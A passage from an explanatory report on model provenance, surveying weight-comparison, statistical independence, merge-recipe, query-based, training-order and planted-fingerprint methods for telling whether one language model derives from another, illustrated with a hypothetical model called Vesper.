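Kim's tokenizer figures were more relevant. Solar shared about 80,000 vocabulary entries with the other model, or 41% of its own 196,000. Kim said that tokenizers from one family usually overlap by more than 70%. The shared entries make up 53% of the other model's vocabulary of about 150,000. Tokenizer overlap isn't decisive, though, because a developer can put a new tokenizer on old weights or train new weights with an old tokenizer.

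### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute from July 2025 is harder to settle. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which determine how much each word fragment draws on the others. It then compared how these standard deviations changed from the first layer to the last in the two models, and found a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir report that pairs of unrelated models in the group's own data scored between roughly 0.3 and 0.7.

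Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model, and said its developers had followed the licences on the open-source code they used. The group's repository later disappeared. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the calculation, and that people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 before anyone compared it with results for unrelated pairs of models.

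Against that background, 0.927 looks suspicious, and it would have been reasonable to investigate further. But it is much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.9 between millions of individual weights. Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and neighbouring points tend to be similar. Similar designs and training settings could easily make the spread of the weights rise steadily with depth in two models, and their curves would then correlate strongly even if the models were unrelated. The background range also depends on which unrelated pairs the group chose, and a fair baseline would include many models with similar designs. I would not accept the accusation on this evidence, though Huawei's denial doesn't disprove it.

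### Testing for independence

Even a good similarity score leaves open how high is high enough. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the two sets of weights are independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂.

A comparison of weights can test the null hypothesis that two models are independent, which holds if they started from independent random weights. They count as independent even if their makers used the same training data or distilled one from the other. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that the models share weights, but it isn't the probability that they are independent, and it doesn't measure how much one inherited from the other.

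The simplest version uses the fact that hidden units can go in any order. Suppose an investigator shuffles the hidden units of the first model at random. Ordinary training treats every unit alike, so a run could just as easily have produced the shuffled version. If the second model is unrelated, it has no reason to resemble the original order more than any shuffled order. If the second model is a fine-tune, its unit 3 will still resemble unit 3 of the original, and shuffling will destroy the match. The investigator makes T shuffled copies and calculates

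p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.01. Much smaller values would require a very large number of copies, so they also devised a faster test. It compares every hidden unit in one model with every unit in the other, finds the best overall matching, and checks whether this matching keeps the units in their original order. For unrelated models the matching is effectively a random shuffle, so the test can calculate an exact p-value without any copies. It then combines the p-values from all the layers using the statistic −2Σ ln p.

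The researchers tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B design and documented origins. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. For all 69, the faster test gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Comparisons of Llama-2-7B with separately trained models gave unremarkable p-values, such as 0.36 and 0.60.

The test still linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion word fragments, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. It also linked Llama-2-70B to Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same shape as Llama-2-70B but came from a separate training run, the result was 0.571.

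Comparing outputs was much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the models' next-word probabilities differed. CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the unrelated first-generation Llama did.

This test requires that training treated the first model's hidden units alike, but it assumes nothing about how the second model was made. An accuser who knows how they trained their own model can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting the other side's account. A high p-value is less informative, because if someone fine-tunes a stolen model and then shuffles its hidden units, their order no longer matches the original's and the test will probably miss the connection.

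Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, for what they call the unconstrained setting, that makes no assumptions about training. In most current language models, each layer multiplies two numbers for every hidden unit, a gate value and an up value. If the gates are reordered, the up values have to be reordered in the same way, or the layer stops working. The test runs text through both models and matches their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both matchings should recover the same shuffle, but if the models are unrelated, there is no reason for the matchings to agree.

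However, nobody has proved that the result is a true p-value, so the researchers had to test whether it behaves like one. Across 141 unrelated pairs, its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. All the related pairs scored close to zero.

They also trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion word fragments, the faster test gave 0.819, showing no sign of a relationship. The unconstrained test's values were less reassuring than the paper suggests, falling from 0.809 at the first checkpoint to 0.443, 0.343 and finally 0.027. At least one of four values would be that low by chance about a tenth of the time, so this may well mean nothing. But commercial models train on hundreds of times more text, so I would like to see the same control after a full training run.

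To imitate a thief disguising a stolen model, the team took Vicuna, a Llama 2 derivative, replaced one layer's hidden units with twice as many randomly initialized ones, and trained the new units to reproduce the original layer's output. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the retrained layer still matched its Llama 2 counterpart every time. A thief could retrain all the layers, which this experiment did not test.

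The unconstrained test can also compare models with different shapes, layer by layer. Meta had said it made Llama-3.2-3B by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied the smaller model's 28, and it suggested that Meta had kept hidden units from throughout each layer, not just from the beginning. In StripedHyena, a hybrid model built partly from Mistral-7B, the test found shared weights in the vocabulary layer and some attention matrices but not throughout the model. For a model like Vesper, a layer-by-layer result like this would be more useful than a single score.

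### Comparing disguised models

Another way to deal with shuffling is to compare something that shuffling can't change. *HuRef* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares products of weight matrices. For example, an attention layer uses the product W_Q W_Kᵀ to decide how relevant one word fragment is to another. A thief can multiply W_Q by some matrix C and adjust W_K to compensate, which makes each matrix look completely different but leaves the product the same. HuRef converts the products into a picture of a dog so that people can read the result, and related models give similar-looking dogs.

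HuRef relies on the observation that the direction of a model's weights hardly changes after pretraining. It withstands simpler attempts to hide a model's origin, but Zhu and colleagues found other changes that defeat it without altering the model's outputs.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a similar product. A typical layer has one matrix that leads into its hidden units, W_in, and one that leads out of them, W_out. Shuffling the units amounts to multiplying by a permutation matrix P on one side and its transpose on the other, and these cancel:

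(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in.

This product, M, can't yet be used to test descent, because training gives it a similar structure in unrelated models. Each layer in these networks adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and after training, M tends to contain a noticeable multiple of the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Thakur and Khoury remove that shared part:

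R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the model. They match up the layers of the two models and average the cosine similarity of the remainders. This is close in spirit to the correction in Pearson's formula, which also subtracts what any two lists would have in common. In small GPT-2-style models, it reduced the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

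Their main language-model test used 45 pairs from three original models, and each model had about 30 million weights. Quantised copies scored 0.999 on average, merged adapters 0.998, fine-tunes 0.980 and pruned copies 0.937. Unrelated models averaged 0.003. Distilled students averaged 0.002 even though they had learned to imitate their teachers' predictions, so the score reflects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour.

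Ordinary cosine similarity also separated every related pair of undisguised models from every unrelated pair, so the new score was unnecessary for them. Its benefit appeared when Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of public chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The new score changed by less than 0.0000001, while cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal. A rival method that first works out the shuffle also worked in their controlled tests, but on the GPT-2 models it took 388 milliseconds per pair, compared with 5 for the new score.

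Retraining and pruning lower the score. Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 against its official chat version but only 0.336 against CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code. In a separate set of very small networks, removing 85% of the weights reduced the lowest score for a descendant to 0.58, while the highest score for an unrelated network was 0.20. The gaps are still clear but narrower, and the right threshold for one design may be wrong for another.

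The baseline for public models is also small, since Thakur and Khoury compared Llama 2 with only seven unrelated models of the same design. The text of their paper puts all seven scores below 0.00005, but their table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. The discrepancy doesn't change the verdict, because 0.336 is hundreds of times higher than even the larger figure. But their formal procedure checks only whether a suspect scores higher than every unrelated model, and with seven of those the p-value can't be lower than 1/8. The practical case for descent therefore depends on the size of the gap. The method also can't compare models with different depths or widths, or show which of two models came first.

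*REEF* (2025) compares representations instead of weights. An investigator feeds the same texts to two models, records the numbers inside each network, and asks whether texts that look alike to one model also look alike to the other. The measure is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y hold the two models' internal numbers, with one row per text and each column's average subtracted, its simplest form is

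CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Shuffling or rotating the units leaves it unchanged, and the two models can have different widths. Bin Adil and Aamir credit REEF with the strongest published resistance to changes in a model, though it needs the computing power to run both.

Unrelated models may also develop similar representations. In Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 test, plain CKA ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 86% of the time, compared with 100% for cosine similarity of the weights. The test doesn't assess REEF directly, because it used tiny models and REEF is a more developed method than plain CKA. Still, a high REEF score needs to be compared with scores for unrelated models, just as much as a high cosine similarity does.

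### Reading a merge from a sample

Comparing complete models takes a lot of downloading. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It samples 32 stretches of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. Their positions depend on a fixed seed and the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same places in any two models of the same shape.

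The tool makes four comparisons. It calculates the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, compares curves like those HonestAGI used, and checks the small lists of normalisation weights and biases. It also compares the matrices' largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and don't change when the matrix is shuffled or rotated. A simple statistical model combines the four results into a probability. The tool reports a parent only at 0.90 or above, and marks anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved.

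Because the sample positions are fixed, modelDNA can also work out the recipe of a merge. Recall that Vesper's language model is half Heron-Clinic and half Heron-Chat. Suppose the sample covers just three weights:

- Heron-Clinic: (0.20, −0.10, 0.05)
- Heron-Chat: (0.24, −0.14, 0.03)
- the merged model: (0.22, −0.12, 0.04)

Each merged weight is the average of the two above it. Averaging the full models and then sampling gives the same three numbers as sampling first and then averaging. In general, if S picks out the sampled positions and αᵢ is each parent's share,

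S(Σ αᵢWᵢ) = Σ αᵢS(Wᵢ).

So the merged model's fingerprint combines its parents' fingerprints in the same proportions as their weights, and an investigator can calculate those proportions without the rest of the weights.

Solving for the shares directly works badly, because fine-tunes of one base are nearly identical and many different mixtures fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares to add up to 1 and subtract the base's weights from each model's, which leaves only the changes. If the base, Heron, has the three weights (0.21, −0.11, 0.05), then Heron-Clinic's changes are (−0.01, 0.01, 0), Heron-Chat's are (0.03, −0.03, −0.02), and the merged model's are (0.01, −0.01, −0.01). The first two lists are easy to tell apart, and adding half of each gives the third.

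Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on real merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose maker had varied the mixture from layer to layer, the shares they recovered for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

The tool nevertheless did not identify Monarch as a merge. It identifies a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, because adding an irrelevant second parent can remove about 25%. Monarch's mixture removed 22%, partly because its maker had used a method that randomly drops some of each parent's changes. The tool also warned that two of the parents were too similar for it to reliably estimate how much each had contributed.

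A more basic difficulty is that the investigator has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the calculation gave one of the model's grandparents a share of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry rather than the mixture used to make the model. If the firm behind Vesper never published Heron-Clinic, an outsider could probably link Vesper to Heron but couldn't recover the half-and-half mixture.

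### Small test sets

To test ordinary parentage, Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 public models whose makers had documented their origins. They scored 13 of them, and the tool ranked the right parent first every time. It made no false accusations in 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.9426 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.6596. (The paper describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty, which can't be right if an unrelated pair scored 0.6596.)

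No errors in 107 is a good result, but a tool with a false-positive rate of nearly 3% would produce it about one time in twenty. On a site with almost three million models, even a 1% rate would lead to tens of thousands of false claims. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge this and describe their result as no errors at the scale they tested.

They left the other two models out of the score because they expected the tool to abstain. One was a heavily quantised copy whose packed weights the tool couldn't fully read. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier Upstage model made by duplicating layers of a 32-layer model to get 48. The tool returned "no match" for SOLAR, with a note that the number of layers differed. A reader who missed the note could easily take this as evidence that SOLAR was independent, but the tool doesn't check for rearranged layers.

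Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which combines five signals, had a similarly sized test. Cisco reported 96.4% accuracy on 111 pairs of models, which corresponds to four errors. If those pairs were a random sample of the models that people need to check, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. They aren't a random sample, and neither are Bin Adil and Aamir's, because researchers can only use models whose ancestry is already established. Investigators most want to test models with hidden or disputed origins, which are probably harder.

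Cisco leaves tokenizers out of the kit's score. This is clearly right under its definition of descent, because separately trained models can share a tokenizer. For instance, the Pythia models and Stability AI's first StableLM models both use the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX. Counting a match as evidence would raise the score for the pairs that are easiest to confuse. A shared tokenizer can still be a useful reason to run the weight comparison.

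### Parent, child or sibling

When two models share weights, the first may have come from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third model. Zhu and colleagues' tests don't distinguish between these possibilities, and Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions. Dates often help. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Miqu leaked the following January, so their order is clear without a statistical test. Dates are less useful when two models appeared within weeks of each other, or when a developer trained a model long before publishing it.

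*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* tries to identify the direct parent. One of the cases it considers is a fraudster who wants credit for a popular model and presents its grandparent as the parent. A plain similarity score might well accept the claim, since a grandparent's weights are also close. The method instead takes the claimed parent's weights θ_P, the child's weights θ_C and the parent's own starting weights θ₀, and builds a third network:

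θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This network is supposed to contain whatever the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. An investigator gives all three networks the same test inputs and converts their responses into vectors. If the claimed parent is the real one, the child's vector and the third network's vector should add up to the parent's.

In the paper's theorem, this agreement is a necessary condition for direct descent. Failing the test would count against a claimed parent, but passing it wouldn't prove that no other model fits equally well. The method also needs the parent's starting weights, which the paper assumes a model platform will hold securely. Most developers don't publish them, so for now an investigator would usually have to ask the claimed parent's owner for them, and the owner may be the person making the claim.

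## Can descent be detected by querying a model?

Outsiders can't compare weights that a company keeps on its own servers. If the firm behind Vesper sold access to the model instead of publishing it, outsiders could only send it text and study the replies. A chat website returns only the reply. Some programming interfaces (APIs) also return the probability of each token, the word fragment that a language model reads or writes. The most useful ones return the probability that the model assigns to every token in a passage the user supplies. Tests that rely on this kind of access work fairly well on ordinary open models, but most of them measure resemblance, and two models can resemble each other without sharing weights.

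*Matching Pairs* (Foley, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the problem of finding the pretrained model behind a fine-tuned language model. Its best method identified the correct pretrained model for 8 out of 10 fine-tuned models.

### Why a derivative answers like its parent

Fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so it usually changes a model's next-token probabilities only slightly. This similarity is easiest to detect with unusual prompts. Almost any English model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there is not evidence of shared descent. "The bright star known as Antares was visible even from" has many reasonable continuations, and which one a model produces depends on small biases left over from pretraining. Fine-tuning on clinic notes, for example, is unlikely to change those biases much.

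Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, measured how far apart models' predictions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models, p and q, is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)),

summed over possible texts x. It is zero if the models always give the same probabilities. The researchers estimated it from the probabilities that models assigned to 10,000 texts. Across 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base, the median was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 2.1 for random pairs. The gap was narrower among Mistral-type models, at 0.32 against 0.79. Fine-tunes also varied a lot. For Llama-3 models the median distance to the base was 0.20 but the mean was 0.67, so a few heavily changed models must have ended up a long way from their parents.

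### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this resemblance into a statistical test. They had five popular language models write incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, avoiding any with an obvious next word. The tester sends the same T prompts to the suspect model g and a possible parent f, and compares only the first token of each reply. The match rate is

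μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where 1[ ] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A match rate means little without a baseline. Among the smaller pretrained models in the study, the average pair matched on 33% of prompts, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 matched on 64%. The tester therefore also measures the rate μᵢ between the suspect and each of several control models, which do similar work but are definitely not its ancestors. For each control, a z-test checks whether μ is higher than μᵢ by more than the luck of the prompts would explain. The usual formula is

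z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/T),

where p̄ is the average of the two rates.

With many controls, one comparison could look significant by luck. To correct for this, the Holm-Bonferroni method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m controls, the smallest must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The test declares descent only if every comparison passes.

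Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to Vesper, Heron and three controls, and Vesper matches Heron on 520 of them.

| Control | Matches with Vesper | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 400 | 5.38 | 0.00000004 | 0.017 |
| B | 455 | 2.91 | 0.0018 | 0.025 |
| A | 470 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the test links Vesper to Heron. If control A had matched on 490 prompts, z would be 1.34 and the p-value 0.09, and the test would return "no". That result wouldn't be evidence of independence, because with 3,000 prompts and the same match rates, the p-value would be 0.01 and the test would return "yes".

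Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. One benchmark had ten well-known pretrained models and ten fine-tunes of each, and the other had 57 smaller pretrained models and 383 derivatives. The tester had to pick the parent from all the pretrained models in the benchmark. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of its claims were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives (recall). Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the second benchmark, because the researchers inferred part of that benchmark's family history from model names, descriptions and similar weights.

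Extra prompts improved recall but reduced precision. A larger sample can detect slighter resemblances, which are less likely to come from descent. The p-value accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. This method tests whether the suspect is more like the proposed parent than like the controls, whereas Zhu and colleagues' weight test is for whether two models are independent.

The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two unrelated coding models may look closely related if all the controls are general chatbots.

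When the tester started with one suspected parent, precision was close to 100%. But the researchers chose the false parents at random, and most were probably easy to reject. Real accusations tend to start when somebody notices a resemblance, so this figure overstates the precision to expect in a dispute.

The tester can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most. This cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with similar accuracy, though the selected prompts no longer satisfy the assumptions behind the p-values.

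Merged models are also difficult to trace. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most methods either test one pair at a time or pick the single most similar candidate. In the version of Nikolić's test that searches for a parent, the best candidate has to beat all the others by a significant margin. If Heron-Clinic and Heron-Chat were both candidates and matched Vesper about equally often, the test would report no parent, even though both are Vesper's parents.

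### Agreement without descent

Models with the same training data may agree for that reason alone. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked this with two Pythia models of 1.4 billion weights. They were trained separately, one on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The two models matched on 79.8% of prompts, while a fine-tune of the first model matched it on only 77.1%. With ten of Nikolić's control models, which matched on 49–65%, the test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two Pythia models, even though they were independent.

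This was a hard case for the test. The prompts came from the Pile, which both models had probably seen, and none of the controls was a Pythia model. A control with the same training data would have raised the baseline. But an auditor who doesn't know the suspect model's training data can't be sure of choosing such a control.

Kishino and colleagues have figures that support the objection. Pythia models of 410 million weights that differed only in their random seed were about 0.11 bits per byte apart, much closer than the typical fine-tune was to its base. (Their test texts also came from the Pile.)

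A shared teacher or similar fine-tuning could cause the same problem. If two companies tune unrelated models on dialogues from one commercial chatbot, both models may pick up its phrasing. An auditor can reduce the risk by using controls with the same subject, similar tuning and, where possible, the same data. A better solution is to look for a trace that the training data alone couldn't leave.

### The order of the training data

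Kuditipudi and colleagues found such a trace in the order of a model's training texts, which developers normally shuffle at random before training. A model memorizes all its texts faintly, but the later ones slightly better. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the new.

An owner who kept the order can use it to test a suspect model. The owner takes a sample of training passages xᵢ, records when each appeared, tᵢ, and asks the suspect's API for the log-likelihood of each passage. The statistic is

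ρ = Spearman(log P_suspect(xᵢ), tᵢ).

Spearman correlation (ρ) is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. If the suspect descends from the owner's model, it should assign slightly higher probability to passages that came later in the owner's training order, so ρ should be positive. ρ should be close to zero if another company trained on exactly the same texts in its own random order, or if the two models have similar tuning or learned from the same third model. The owner can calculate an exact p-value without choosing any controls, because the shuffle was random.

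Some passages are easy for every model, which adds noise. The owner can reduce this noise by using log(P_suspect/P_reference), where the reference model is known to be independent. This cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a small correlation ρ and n passages, the test value is roughly ρ√n. A correlation of 0.01 gives a value of 1 with 10,000 passages, which could easily occur by chance. With a million passages, it gives a value of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

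Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public derivatives of Pythia models and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of them. The other four were small models, and three of them predicted ordinary text much worse than their base models did. For 12 models from the OLMo family, every p-value was below 10⁻⁴ and nine were below 10⁻¹³. The trace also survived further training on 544 billion tokens in one OLMo model, which still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

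The test also revealed a labeling error in a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model is labeled as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its likelihoods showed no link to the training order of that dataset. They matched the order of the original Pile instead, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The paper's main text gives the size of the Pythia query set as 100,000 tokens, but an appendix gives it as 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens. The appendix is almost certainly right, because 100,000 tokens would make only about 1,600 passages, and some of the reported p-values would then require correlations above 0.5. For OLMo, the appendix gives one million passages, or five million for one version.

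If the API returns only text, the owner can send the start of a passage and check whether the model produces the right next token. Doing this once for each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B itself. The researchers estimated that a typical test using probabilities would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 price for GPT-4.1 mini. The millions of requests are a bigger obstacle than the money, because a provider would probably notice them.

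Sometimes an owner can't query the suspect and has only text it may have written, such as posts from a social media account. Searching the text for phrases from the training data gave consistent results only with several hundred thousand tokens. A second method repeats the last part of the owner's model's training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained copies. It needed as few as 320 tokens with very small models, but it stopped working once somebody had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

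A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on the owner's training run, but it doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, since a model trained on the owner's generated text might in principle pick up the same trace. The test also requires the training order, which most developers keep private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. An outside judge would also need evidence that the order is genuine, because a dishonest accuser could query the suspect first and then invent an order to fit the answers. A signed and dated hash of the order, made before the suspect model existed, would rule this out.

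### Fingerprints planted in advance

An owner can also prepare for a dispute before releasing a model. For example, it could train the model to answer a secret phrase with a random string of 40 ones and zeros, then later enter the phrase into any model it suspects. An unrelated model would have about one chance in a trillion of producing the string, even if it had been trained on the same public data. Some researchers call this planted response a watermark and reserve "fingerprint" for features that arise naturally in training, while others call both fingerprints.

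Planted fingerprints are easier to interpret than natural ones because they don't depend on a baseline of similar models. But only the owner can plant one, and only in copies it hasn't released. A security team tracing somebody else's model has to use the traces left by ordinary training. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* adds that planting requires expensive retraining and may make the model worse.

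The owner also has to keep the phrase secret, because anyone who learns it can block it or train the response away. A public demonstration may therefore make the fingerprint useless for later tests. Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage the fingerprint, so its absence doesn't show that a model is independent. Many planted fingerprints are technically backdoors with a harmless response, which could worry a buyer who finds one without an explanation.

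### Which model came first

The training-order test can link a model to its base, but it doesn't arrange the base's descendants into a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* proposes a method for building that tree, called TRACE-Edge. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its fine-tuning examples, and that a child model inherits this increase from its parent.

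The tester needs sample questions and answers for every task that anyone used for fine-tuning in the family. For each task τ, it calculates how much more likely the correct answers are under a possible child m than under a possible parent f:

δ_τ(f → m) = average of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)],

where S is the average log-likelihood per token of answer y to question x. If f is the real parent, δ should be large for one task, the one used to make m, and close to zero for the rest. The score for each possible link is

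s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest values and δ_min is the smallest.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Heron on maths to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B. Maths training raises the average log-likelihood of maths answers by 0.5, and translation training raises it by 0.4 for translation answers. From A to B, only translation improves, so the score is 0.4. From B to A, translation gets worse by 0.4, so the score is −0.4. From Heron to B, both tasks improve, so the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A is therefore the best parent for B. TRACE-Edge scores every ordered pair of models this way, then uses a standard algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score.

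The researchers built 25 trees to test it, five for each of five designs, with seven or nine models per tree. The table shows the share of models each method attached to the right parent.

| Method | Using the fine-tuning examples | Using new examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| TRACE-Set, which compares lists of learned tasks | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| Matching tokens | 0.620 | 0.507 |
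| Attaching every model to the root | 0.317 | 0.317 |

TRACE-Edge was the best method only when the tester lacked the original examples, and its lead over simple token matching was then small compared with the variation between trees. On trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.233, below the 0.333 from attaching every model to the root. The likelihood increase seems to come mostly from memorizing particular examples, and less from skill at the task. With the original examples, the signal correctly identified 22 of 24 tasks inherited from an ancestor, but only 11 with new examples.

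The conditions were also favourable, since the tester knew the root and all the tasks and didn't have to deal with merges. Comparing weights recovered every link in the same trees, but not the direction of each link. For now, TRACE-Edge is better suited to checking a contractor's account of its own fine-tuning, where the customer may have the training examples, than to working out how the models in an unknown family on Hugging Face are related.

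### System prompts, sampling and updates

Customers usually reach a model through a product that changes the model's input. The provider may put hidden instructions (a system prompt) before the user's text, and a chat template adds markers that separate the speakers. If a tester sends half a sentence about Antares, a chat assistant may ask what the user wants instead of finishing the sentence, and the tester then learns very little about the model's parent from its first token.

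Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, measured this effect on 770 pairs of models. When both models received plain text, Nikolić's test scored a randomly chosen related pair higher than an unrelated one 98.8% of the time. When the possible parent was a pretrained model given plain text and many of the suspects used chat templates, the figure fell to 46.1%, no better than chance.

The Stemma method uses multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording matter less. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of descent than shared correct answers, so it uses 40 questions that the source model confidently gets wrong, with the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It gives priority to questions that an unrelated model answers differently. In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B,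 a separate model, did so on 10.

Stemma found 87.8% of related model pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs. It found 93.5% in a second experiment that varied the system prompts, role-play instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings. But Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

Stemma only partly answers the objection about shared data. Its tests include Qwen models with similar designs and training recipes but separate origins, which makes the comparison harder and more realistic. But if two makers used data containing the same error, comparing their models with an unrelated background model might not reveal that the error is common. Stemma also counts distilled models as related, so its results don't show how often a shared teacher would mislead the test. It assumes, as Nikolić and colleagues do, that nobody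 is trying to evade detection. Its questions come from a public exam set, so a provider could train its model to answer them differently.

Two copies of the same model can give different answers, because many products sample tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two copies will choose the same token 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. A tester can set the randomness to zero if the API allows it, or repeat each prompt and use the most common answer, which multiplies the number of queries.

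Silent updates are harder to correct for. The experiments above all used fixed models, but a provider can replace the model behind an API without telling anyone. Suppose Heron matches the old model on 52% of prompts and its unrelated replacement on 40%. If the provider switches halfway through a test, the result will be 46%, which might look like the result from an unrelated model. An auditor can repeat a few fixed prompts throughout the test to check for a sudden change, and should record the date of every query. A customer who wants to know whether later versions still come from the agreed base will have to repeat the test after each update.

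## What does a borrowed encoder carry with it?

Vesper's image encoder has a separate history from Heron's and may derive from earlier models built in another country. Its origins matter because the language model receives only the encoder's output, not the scan itself.

### From pixels to words

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai et al., 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which an image passes through an encoder, a projector and a language model. Suppose a user gives Alibaba's Qwen2-VL an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The program cuts it into 256 patches, in 16 rows of 16, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through many layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the others. After a few layers, the vector for a patch of brown fur may reflect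 that the fur belongs to a dog's ear.

The projector then combines each two-by-two block of vectors into one and converts it to the width the language model uses. That leaves 64 vectors, and two markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66 tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the successor model, Qwen2.5-VL, places the image vectors in the language model's context alongside the vectors for words. Sound is processed similarly, with short stretches of a recording in place of patches.

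If x is the image, E the encoder and P the projector, the language model calculates

p(answer | question, P(E(x))).

Suppose two scans, x₁ and x₂, differ only in a hairline fracture. If E(x₁) = E(x₂), then P(E(x₁)) = P(E(x₂)), and the language model will give the same answer for both scans. Fine-tuning the projector or the language model can't change this, because each still receives the same input for both scans.

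Encoders rarely give different images identical vectors. More often the vectors differ very slightly, and later stages can learn to amplify the difference if they get enough examples and other variation doesn't obscure it. A language model can also guess a missing detail from context, such as an illegible word in a familiar phrase. This works for reading a street sign, but guessing whether a medical image shows a fracture could be dangerous.

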